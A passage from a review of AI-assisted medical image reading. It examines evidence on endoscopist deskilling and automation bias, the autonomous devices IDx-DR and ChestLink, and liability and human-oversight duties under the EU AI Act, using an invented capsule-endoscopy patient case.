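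Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that, if using AI makes endoscopists perform worse without it, the control groups in earlier AI trials may have performed below their former standard, making the software look more useful than it was. Zhou answers that this is hard to support without checking whether the control endoscopists in each trial had already used AI. The same check would be worthwhile for any study that compares software with unaided clinicians.

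### Later studies of detection without AI

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

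| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The less experienced group benefited while the software was on, but after adjustment for patient mix they were no better afterwards than before. They had also gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, and learning from it could have hidden some loss.

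The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and, if so, were unlikely to have become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when they tested the endoscopists. The Norwegians no longer had AI, while the Poles were still using it on other days, so any harm might be temporary.

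A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms for three years, so procedures with and without it continued side by side, much as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also says that the Polish drop was largest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were experienced. As in Norway, three years of practice could have offset some harm.

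*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may distract endoscopists from serious lesions by drawing their attention to trivial ones. In those data, endoscopists working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger and more than twice as many invasive cancers. However, invasive cancers are usually among the easier lesions to see, so the twofold difference may mean that more patients with cancer happened to go to the rooms without AI, despite the matching. The letter argues from the very low P values that the difference is not due to chance, but low P values do not rule out a difference between the patients.

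On balance, colonoscopy prompts seem unlikely to cause lasting loss of skill in experienced endoscopists, though lapses of attention remain possible. This is only partly reassuring for capsule endoscopy. Endoscopists who use prompts keep practising because they still search the whole bowel in every procedure, whereas clinicians who read only selected images stop searching whole videos. ARTIC's readers already had long practice with full videos, but someone who trains on selected images may never learn to search one. None of the capsule studies described here tested readers after a long period of reading only selected images.

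### Lesions without a box

Automation bias can affect a reader whose skill is intact. The SEE-AI study is useful for examining this bias because its readers had the whole video. Miyazono and colleagues used 249 small-bowel examinations from six Japanese hospitals. Two experienced endoscopists each read about half of them with boxes drawn by the software and the other half without, so every video had one assisted and one unaided reading. A third endoscopist settled disagreements. With AI, the readers found 1,532 of 1,550 lesions (98.8%), compared with 1,339 (86.4%) without it.

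Toth and Koulaouzidis worry about automation bias because all 1,532 lesions had a box. Whether their worry is justified depends on the other 18 lesions, which only the unaided reader found.

If the software boxed all 18 lesions, the assisted readers overlooked or dismissed the boxes. The study would then contain no known lesion without a box, so it could not show whether the readers were still searching the rest of the picture. If the software boxed none of the 18, the result would be strong evidence of automation bias, because the assisted readers missed all 18 lesions that a colleague had found unaided. At the usual unaided rate of 86%, they should have found about 15, or somewhat fewer if these lesions were unusually hard to see.

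Miyazono and colleagues link many of the misses to bubbles, debris or a partial view, which may have hindered the software. It therefore probably drew no box around some of the 18, but the paper doesn't give the number.

The boxes also seem to have changed how readers searched. Mean reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes, which Miyazono and colleagues attribute mainly to the boxes directing readers' attention to suspicious areas. If so, readers presumably spent less time on everything else.

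The software drew an average of 1,470 boxes per examination, and 63.4% of all boxes were not on a confirmed lesion. The readers still reported very few false findings, so they seem to have been good at rejecting wrong boxes. Noticing that a box is missing is a different task, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look for one. Toth and Koulaouzidis want future studies to report how often experts, non-experts and trainees find lesions in the unmarked parts of a video. They also warn that less experienced readers may cope worse with so many wrong boxes.

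### The UK double-headed capsule study

Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, studied 242 patients at two UK centres, using a capsule with a camera at each end. Seven experienced readers divided the videos among themselves and first read them in the standard way. Weeks or months later, they read them again with software that cut the number of small-bowel images per examination from about 96,700 to about 15,400. Two experts read every video to provide the reference standard. This is better than ARTIC's arrangement because the experts could find lesions that both readings had missed.

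According to the abstract, AI raised specificity from 85.3% with standard reading to 96.5%, and left sensitivity about the same, at 96.5% with standard reading and 95.3% with AI. The figures for standard reading cannot be right. By the paper's own count, standard reading missed 19 of the 128 patients with a diagnostic finding (one that explained why they needed the examination), so its sensitivity was 85.2%. The number of false positives for each reading can be calculated from the share of patients in whom it reported such a finding.

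| | Diagnostic findings detected (of 128 patients) | False positives (of 114 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reading | 109 | 4 |
| AI-assisted reading | 122 | 4 |

AI-assisted reading therefore improved sensitivity and left specificity unchanged at 96.5%, which is the opposite of the abstract's conclusion. The paper seems to have swapped standard reading's sensitivity and specificity with standard reading's predictive values. The separate results for suspected inflammatory bowel disease, anaemia and bleeding fit the corrected figures, because in each case AI-assisted reading had higher sensitivity than standard reading and the same specificity.

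There were four false positives in each reading, so there is no sign that the software led readers to call healthy patients abnormal, a possibility the Deep Capsule study had left open. The UK readers may have remembered some videos from the first reading, which would have helped them find more the second time. With AI, they still missed lesions in six patients. Mushtaq and colleagues do not report whether the software had selected those lesions, so it is impossible to tell whether the readers never saw them or saw them and passed over them.

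### What a direct test would measure

All these studies look for automation bias in ordinary readings, where it is hard to isolate. When an endoscopist in Montreal agreed with a wrong label, they may have deferred to the software, or the polyp may have been hard for anyone to classify.

An experiment could separate the two by giving clinicians wrong output on purpose. Researchers might remove the box from a real ulcer, or put one on normal bowel, and count the errors. A second group would read the same images without software. If 10% of unaided readers missed the ulcer and 40% missed it after the software had passed over it, the extra 30 points would measure the effect of the software's silence. (These numbers are invented.)

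None of the colonoscopy or capsule studies described here did this, so they don't show how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments on related questions. In one, endoscopists' eyes moved less when polyp-detection software was on, which might mean they searched either more efficiently or less thoroughly. In the other, physicians reading mammograms became significantly worse at detection when they expected AI support. The mammography result is closer to automation bias, because it suggests that merely expecting help can make people search less carefully.

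### Safeguards and the failures they address

**A first read before the software's output appears** protects against both unseen images and deference to the software, because the clinician looks at everything and commits to an opinion first. A first read of a polyp during colonoscopy takes only seconds. The Montreal hospital's registered study uses this order and should show how often the software changes endoscopists' minds.

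In capsule reading, having clinicians read every examination in full before seeing the software's output would cancel the time saved. A hospital could instead require this for a random sample. At ARTIC's reading times, a full first read of one examination in 20 would add less than two minutes per examination on average. This would show how often the software left out a lesion that a person could find, and how often readers abandoned a correct finding after seeing the output. It would protect patients outside the sample only through any changes the hospital made as a result.

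**Periods without AI** may not prevent deskilling, although they are the obvious remedy. The endoscopists in the Polish study already had regular days without AI, and their detection rate fell on those days. If AI caused the drop, alternating days did not prevent it, and patients examined without AI received poorer examinations as a result. The Japanese endoscopists worked under a similar arrangement and showed no decline. The Norwegian study found no loss of skill, so it cannot show whether a longer break would restore it. For now, the better reason for such periods is that they let a hospital measure how well its clinicians perform without AI.

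**Planted test cases** could do that with far fewer examinations. A hospital would add recorded videos with known lesions to a reader's ordinary list, remove the software's marks from those lesions, and withdraw the cases before anyone acted on the reports. A reader who normally finds 85% of such lesions would find 12 or fewer out of 20 less than 1% of the time, so a score that low would be a clear warning. The Polish study had about 40 procedures per endoscopist in each period, which its team considered too few to judge individuals. Planted cases are more informative because every one contains a lesion. Nobody can plant a polyp in a live colonoscopy, but endoscopists could take the same test on recordings.

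The test has to match the way the clinician works. When the clinician watches the full video, a test lesion that the software has not marked shows whether they still look outside the software's boxes. When the clinician sees only images selected by the software, an unmarked lesion would never reach them, so the hospital would have to place the test lesion among those images. This would show whether the clinician recognises a lesion on the screen, the step at which ARTIC's readers missed seven patients, but would provide no information about lesions the software leaves out.

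None of the studies described here tested planted cases, so the argument for them rests on reasoning. The same goes for two other measures that Budzyń and colleagues want researchers to study, software that explains its output and "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people stop and think before they accept an answer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a narrative review, reports no consensus on the best way for endoscopists and AI to work together. Hospitals that have a legal duty to guard against automation bias (covered in a later section) therefore have little evidence to help them choose a method.

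## Autonomous reading already in use: diabetic eye disease and chest X-rays

Removing the clinician from a reading removes the risk that they will defer to the software, but the software then has to be good enough alone. Regulators have accepted that software is good enough for a few tasks outside endoscopy. In April 2018 FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs. It was the first device in any field of medicine that FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

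### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, when patients often have no symptoms, so people with diabetes should have regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of those in the United States keep to the schedule. IDx-DR was meant to reach the rest at the clinics where they already go for their diabetes.

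The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care practices in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye, and the software returned one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. ("More than mild" includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. It is the stage at which guidelines recommend considering treatment.)

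| | Patients | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Value the trial had to rule out | Value expected in planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2) | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7) | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Gradable images | 819 of 852 | 96.1% (94.6 to 97.3) | none given | none given |

The specificity estimate is slightly higher than the raw 89.5% because it corrects for the team seeking out people with poorly controlled diabetes partway through the trial to get enough cases.

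According to the abstract, the device beat endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. In the methods section, however, those figures are the results the team expected, and the statistical tests were against 75% and 77.5%. The whole confidence interval for specificity still lies above 82.5%, but the interval for sensitivity goes down to 81.8%. The trial therefore showed that the device finds more than three-quarters of cases, but not that it finds more than 85%.

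The device may be suitable for working alone even though it misses one case in eight. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. For many of these patients, the realistic alternative was no examination.

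IDx, the maker, funded the trial, and Abràmoff created the device. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and prevented the company from accessing the images and results until the data were final.

### What made autonomy defensible

The device is labelled only for detecting diabetic eye disease, so the trial could test everything claimed for it. But the software can miss other conditions. Among the 819 patients, 11 had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. It flagged 13 of the 26 with drusen or atrophy, which can indicate macular degeneration. A "not detected" result therefore doesn't mean that the eyes are healthy, and a clinic that told patients so would be going beyond the evidence.

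The reference standard came from better images than the software used. Certified photographers photographed each patient again in stereo, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and added a scan of its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result. This standard could reveal disease that was invisible in the software's four pictures. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study where experts graded the same images as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop in the trial partly to the stricter standard, and partly to less skilled photography and a less selected group of patients. The expert panels in the capsule studies worked from the capsule's own images, so those studies resemble the laboratory study more than the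 trial.

Because the operators were novices, the trial tested the whole procedure as a clinic would carry it out, including poor photographs. A separate algorithm checked focus, exposure, colour and field of view within seconds, while the patient was still there. The operator had three attempts and, if those failed, gave drops to widen the pupils and had three more. Only 64.7% of patients had photographs that passed the check at the first attempt, and 23.6% needed the drops.

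The device never gave a diagnosis for 33 patients, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The published sensitivity excludes these patients. Counting the 10 as misses would lower it to 83%. Excluding them is fair as long as the clinic sends patients without a diagnosis for an ordinary eye examination, because then withholding a result is safer than guessing.

Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who examines them before anyone starts treatment. Each of the 65 false alarms in the trial would have led to an unnecessary appointment, but not to unnecessary treatment.

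### The maker's promise to accept liability

The company includes liability in its definition of autonomy. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, a paper by Abramoff, Tobey and Char on the company's website, defines autonomous AI in healthcare as making clinical decisions without human oversight, with a creator that "assumes medical liability". A product that works alone but leaves the doctor liable for its mistakes doesn't meet that definition.

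Abràmoff argued at a virtual meeting that a primary care doctor who uses the device is in effect outsourcing the eye examination, and should not be liable for a decision the doctor did not make (Robeznieks, *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*). IDx also bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Accompanying Liability Risks* (Fornadel and Moran, 2020).

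The American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position. Its *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) calls on developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and to carry suitable insurance. It also opposes using AI to replace human intelligence. The AMA has since emphasized that point more, and in June 2026 it adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker (Physicians Practice, 2026). This principle is compatible with holding developers liable for errors, but a company would probably find it harder to win doctors' support for a new autonomous device now than in 2019.

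The creator's promise to accept liability has conditions. According to the systematic review *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, Abràmoff and co-workers hold the creator liable if the clinic used the device properly and within its label, and make the clinic responsible for proper use. A clinic that tested someone already diagnosed with retinopathy might therefore lose the protection. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) note that creators may also negotiate a cap on their total liability, so a hospital would need to read the contract to know how much the creator would cover.

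The arrangement is still unusual. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes it as contractual and "exceptional". The opposite is true of the capsule products, since ProScan's label leaves assessment of its findings to the clinician.

### IDx-DR outside the trial

*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) compared the software's results with those of two retinal specialists at an eye hospital in Lausanne. Of 1,350 patients, 209 (15.5%) had images of insufficient quality. The specialists agreed with all 795 results of "no retinopathy", and the paper concluded that clinicians can fully trust a negative result.

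That claim goes somewhat too far. The programme included only low-risk patients whose first full examination had found no retinopathy. Among those with usable images, the specialists found disease in 127 patients, and it was more than mild in four. The software flagged all four, but that is far too few patients to show how often it would miss disease that needs treatment.

The software classed 102 patients as having moderate or severe retinopathy, but the specialists agreed that the disease was more than mild in only those four. At this threshold, which is the one FDA authorised, the software correctly passed 1,039 of the 1,137 patients without more than mild disease. This is a specificity of 91.4%, slightly above the 90.7% in the trial. Nearly every positive result was false because very few patients had significant disease.

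*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 63.4% of 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital received a grade. Staff could not take a full set of images in 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images as inadequate in 26.1%. The protocol allowed no pupil-widening drops and no retakes after a rejection. The 63.4% is close to the 64.7% of trial patients who had a successful first attempt, which suggests that the trial's 96% depended heavily on trying again.

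The patients without a grade also differed from those with one. They were older, and 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye had no usable set of images. A device that gives no result when images are poor will more often fail to give one to the patients who most need it, so it is safe only if somebody follows up the patients without a result.

When the software did give a grade, it matched the ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of cases, overstated the disease in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues say that overstating the disease does not endanger patients. But it does fill specialists' appointments, which the device was partly meant to save.

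Even for a single, well-defined disease, published sensitivities vary considerably and depend on how experts define referable disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Dutch study in which the software found 91% of referable disease under one grading scheme and 68% under another. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, the software found 141 of 142 patients with referable disease but also flagged 191 of the 616 without it.

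There is better evidence that the device gets more people examined. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This is a benefit even if the software is no more accurate than a specialist, because disease cannot be detected early in patients who are never examined.

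### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

ChestLink is a rule-out system. When it classifies a chest X-ray as free of abnormalities with very high confidence, it issues the final report and no radiologist looks at the image. All other X-rays go to a radiologist, prioritised and with suspected findings marked. The software never makes a positive diagnosis alone, so a false alarm only sends a radiologist an X-ray they would have had to read without the software. MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022) described it as the first fully autonomous imaging product with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements.

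Hospitals introduce the software gradually. Oxipit first runs it on the site's own past X-rays and reports, sometimes covering a couple of years, to estimate how many X-rays it could clear with high certainty. Sectra's product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, recommends full autonomy for sites that already run a "semi-autonomous workflow" and are ready to take normal X-rays off the radiologists' list. Radiologists can therefore compare the software with their own practice before they stop reading the X-rays it clears.

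In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, ChestLink could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays from the workload. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said his team found no major mistakes. This is encouraging, but a true rate of about one in 500 could still produce no major mistakes in 1,529 patients, even if all of them had been at risk of one.

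Oxipit claims a sensitivity of 99.9%. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of such software with sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters when nobody checks the readings, because a system with 99% sensitivity wrongly clears 100 of every 10,000 abnormal X-rays, while one with 99.9% wrongly clears 10.

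High sensitivity also limits how much reporting the software can automate. Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. If half of a hospital's chest X-rays were normal and the software cleared 28% of those, it would automate 14% of reporting. To reach 40%, it would have to clear a much larger share of the normal X-rays, even if nearly all the X-rays were normal.

That may be why ChestLink suits check-ups. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes its use at a clinic in Kaunas for preventive examinations of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, not all of them for check-ups. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, the Swedish imaging company completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Sectra now offers ChestLink through its own marketplace.

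Autonomous reporting is still unlawful in the UK because, as Nash and colleagues explain, the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. That obstacle would not apply to capsule endoscopy, which uses no radiation. Nash and colleagues also note that "normal" has no agreed definition. A stable old scar may be unremarkable in an elderly patient but abnormal in a young one, and the number of X-rays the software can clear depends on the definition used. After a normal X-ray, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan.

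Once radiologists stop reading the cleared X-rays, a hospital can no longer find errors by comparing reports. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. They also worry that radiologists left with only difficult cases might lose their sense of what normal looks like. Mixing some normal X-rays back into the list could help with both problems. Unlike IDx, ChestLink's maker has not settled the liability question for the field. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for errors, and some people argue that the manufacturer should be liable while others say the hospital should.

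### Newer autonomous devices

Most of the later devices are also for diabetic eye disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* describes EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020 after a trial with 942 patients. Its sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was about 96% and its specificity 88%. AEYE-DS works with handheld cameras, and in two studies more than 99% of patients received a result. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written partly by company staff, reports on three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a test by the maker of IDx-DR of a handheld version, LumineticsGo, which needs only one image per eye.

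Autonomous reading is a bigger step for skin cancer, because a missed melanoma can kill. BioWorld reported in February 2025 that DERM, from the UK company Skin Analytics, had received a CE mark for detecting skin cancer autonomously. BioWorld put its accuracy at 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the lesions were cancers, since a program that called every lesion harmless would also have high accuracy where cancer is rare.

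### How capsule reading differs

| | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Capsule reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per patient | 4 | Usually one or two | About 29,000 of the small bowel in ARTIC; more than 50,000 in a colon capsule |
| Question | More than mild retinopathy? | Any abnormality? | Any relevant lesion, and was the examination adequate? |
| Reference standard | Better images of the same eyes, graded independently | Usually radiologists' readings | Usually experts viewing the same recording |
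| After an abnormal result | An eye specialist examines the patient | A radiologist reads the X-ray | Often colonoscopy or enteroscopy |
| After a normal result | Another eye test, usually in a year | Often no planned test | Often no planned test |

The number of images per patient strongly affects how many normal patients are falsely flagged. In its bench test, ProScan correctly passed 97.5% of normal images but only 37% of normal patients. If each normal patient had only four images and errors were independent, it would correctly pass about 90% of them, about the same share as IDx-DR.

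Capsule reading is closer to ChestLink than to IDx-DR in the number of possible diagnoses. A small-bowel reader has to recognise bleeding, ulcers, tumours and several other conditions, some so rare that a trial of a few hundred patients may include no examples. ChestLink deals with this by clearing only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, so most normal X-rays still go to a radiologist. A capsule program could do the same, but the figures for ProScan and Deep Capsule suggest that it might clear few patients.

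The reference standard is the hardest feature to copy in endoscopy. A second camera can photograph the retina in minutes, whereas an independent view of the small bowel requires an invasive procedure. Chest X-ray studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a UK comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 clinical reports. The comparison used the clinicians' opinions to decide which X-rays were normal, so an X-ray with an abnormality that the clinician had missed would count as normal. For colon capsules, colonoscopy offers a partly independent check, provided that patients with normal capsule results also have a colonoscopy.

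The harm from a missed case depends on how soon the patient is examined again. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and guidelines recommend yearly examinations for people with no disease or mild disease, so there should be another chance to find a missed case before the damage is severe. This is less reassuring when fewer than half of patients attend. Polyps also grow slowly, but a patient with a normal colon capsule result may have no further test for years. After a normal small-bowel capsule result, continuing anaemia may prompt another investigation, but a missed tumour that has stopped bleeding may not.

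A false alarm from IDx-DR leads to an eye examination, and one from ChestLink takes up a little of a radiologist's time. A false alarm from a fully automated capsule read could lead to a patient having bowel preparation, sedation and an invasive procedure. A clinician could prevent that by reading the flagged videos first, and the rule-out proposal in a later section is based on this step.

The closest match to IDx-DR in endoscopy is the polyp software in the Montreal trial. It also answered one narrow question about a few square millimetres of tissue, and the laboratory provided an independent answer. It had no label for serrated lesions, just as IDx-DR has none for glaucoma. Unlike a retina, though, a discarded polyp cannot be examined again a year later.

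### What a capsule maker could copy

Much of the trial design would transfer easily to capsule endoscopy. A capsule maker could fix the endpoints in advance, have an outside firm lock the software, test it at ordinary hospitals on every patient who swallows a capsule, and count the examinations for which the software gives no result. The maker could accept liability for findings the software misses when used as labelled, and a hospital could begin by running the software on its own past examinations, as with ChestLink.

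Software could in principle also withhold results from poor images in endoscopy, but the drawbacks would be much greater. IDx-DR gave no result for 4% of patients in its trial after allowing retakes. In CESCAIL, between 23% and 45% of colon capsule examinations were incomplete or not clean enough. Declining to clear such examinations would be appropriate, but it would leave a large share of patients to clinicians. A nurse also can't retake a poor image, because the capsule has moved on, and repeating the examination requires another capsule and another day of bowel preparation.

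The argument that autonomous reading improves access applies least well to capsule endoscopy. IDx-DR brought an examination to people who were not having one. A patient who has swallowed a capsule is already under the care of a hospital that can arrange for someone to read the video, so automation would mainly save time. That could still matter a great deal if patients were waiting weeks for a report, as Nash and colleagues say happens with an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK. But none of the eight comparative small-bowel studies measured time to diagnosis, so it is unknown how much capsule patients would benefit from faster reading.

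## Who answers for a missed lesion: European and US law

Maria, an invented patient, is 62 and anaemic. Gastroscopy and colonoscopy have found no cause, so her hospital gives her a small-bowel capsule. The capsule films a small tumour that bleeds on and off, but the software scores all eleven images of it below its threshold. The hospital tells Maria that the examination was normal. Iron tablets correct her blood count for a while, but fourteen months later she has a severe bleed, and a doctor reviews the recording and finds the tumour within minutes.

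Suppose the hospital uses selected-image reading, and the software picks out about 1,200 other images, all harmless. A gastroenterologist looks through them in four minutes and signs the report. Or suppose the read is fully automated, and the normal result reaches Maria and her family doctor before any clinician has opened the video. Maria's legal position differs between the two cases, even though the miss and the injury are the same.

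Maria could bring a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the software's manufacturer. Claims against clinicians and hospitals usually depend on fault, meaning that someone fell short of a reasonable standard of care, while claims against a manufacturer usually depend on a product defect. Even excellent software misses some lesions, so there may well have been no fault and no defect, and she may get nothing. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the fault-based systems of the United States and the United Kingdom with those of Sweden and New Zealand, which can compensate patients without proof that an individual was to blame.

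El‐Sayed and colleagues expect responsibility to shift towards hospitals and manufacturers as automation increases. They borrow the 0-to-5 scale for self-driving cars and put capsule software with final human verification at Level 3. The comparison fails in a case like Maria's because a Level 3 car alerts the driver to take over when it detects a situation it can't handle, whereas software that overlooks a tumour hasn't detected a problem and so gives no alert.

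### How capsule software becomes "high-risk"

In the European Union, software that informs a diagnosis is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The MDR puts such software in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, must examine it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's article *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats an AI product as high-risk if the MDR covers it and a third party must assess it. Capsule software meets both conditions whether or not a clinician checks its output.

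The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This set of amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Medical devices belong to the second group.

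The Omnibus did not change the status of medical devices, so manufacturers must comply with both the AI Act and the MDR. The European Parliament had proposed moving devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements would have applied to manufacturers only through the device rules, but the final compromise did not include this change. To reduce duplication, the European Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit AI Act requirements where the MDR already gives equal or better protection, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework and give the AI Act a limited role.

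The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only efficiency or convenience. A capsule manufacturer probably couldn't rely on this exclusion, even though the stated purpose of the US products is to save time. Reading software sold on its own is itself the device, so it doesn't need to be a safety component to count as high-risk. When the software is built into a larger product, its failure can still endanger a patient's health.

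Software on the market before August 2028 is generally exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The Act treats a change of intended purpose as a substantial modification, so a manufacturer that turned an older reading aid into a fully automated reader would probably lose the exemption. Maria's case assumes that the hospital examined her in October 2028 with software that first went on sale the month before, so all the new European rules apply.

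### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Its fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What overseers must be able to do | Selected-image reading | Fully automated read |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor how it works | The clinician needs to know which lesions the software tends to miss | Someone has to track results across many patients, including a sample of normal ones |
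| Stay aware of automation bias | The clinician must not take 1,200 harmless images as proof of a healthy bowel | Nobody reads the images, but the family doctor may trust the result too much |
| Interpret the output correctly | "Not selected" means a score below the threshold, not an absence of disease | The result has to state what the software looked for and whether the video was complete |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | The clinician can open the full video | Someone must be able to order a clinician's reading |
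| Stop the system | The hospital returns to full-video reading | The hospital withholds automatic results and passes the videos to clinicians |

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to supply the software in a way that enables Maria's gastroenterologist to stay aware of automation bias. It does not require the gastroenterologist to be free of that bias. A warning and some training might be enough to comply, although it is unknown whether either makes people read more carefully.

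The power to override was also weaker in Maria's case than it sounds. The gastroenterologist could have opened the full video at any time, but nothing in the selected images gave a reason to. A manufacturer could make this power more useful by having the software show a random stretch of unselected video, or prompt the reader to open the full recording when the selected images don't explain the patient's anaemia.

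A hospital can switch off a fully automated system immediately, but someone then has to read the videos from patients who are still having capsule examinations. If the hospital has let its trained readers go, or they have lost practice, it will have to stop the service as well.

### Whether a fully automated read could comply

On the strict reading of Article 14, a clinician must be able to intervene in each patient's case before the result takes effect. The strongest support for this is the override duty, which refers to a decision "in any particular situation". If nobody looks at Maria's examination, nobody can decide to disregard the software in her situation. Oversight under the Act is also meant to prevent or minimise risks to health. An audit that finds the tumour a year later does little for her, though it may protect other patients.

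On the permissive reading, people must oversee the system but need not check every result. The Act defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy and requires oversight that fits the level, which would make little sense if a person had to confirm every output. Article 14 also requires that at least two people normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required a check of each result for medical devices too, but did not.

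The permissive interpretation fits the text better, but it does not allow every design. A product that sent results directly to patients and gave nobody the power to question them would fail under either interpretation. A product that held each result for a few days, let the referring doctor request a clinician's reading, and stopped automatically when an audit found too many misses would have a good chance of complying. Even that design might not have saved Maria, because her doctor had no particular reason to request a reading.

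No court has settled the question for medical devices, and none can apply the high-risk rules to them before August 2028. ChestLink, which already clears normal chest X-rays in Europe, would be an obvious test case, but the exemption for older products may delay such a case.

### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

Under the Act, the hospital is the "deployer", and Article 26 sets out its duties. It must use the software according to the instructions, monitor how the software works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the software endangers patients, it must stop using the software and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

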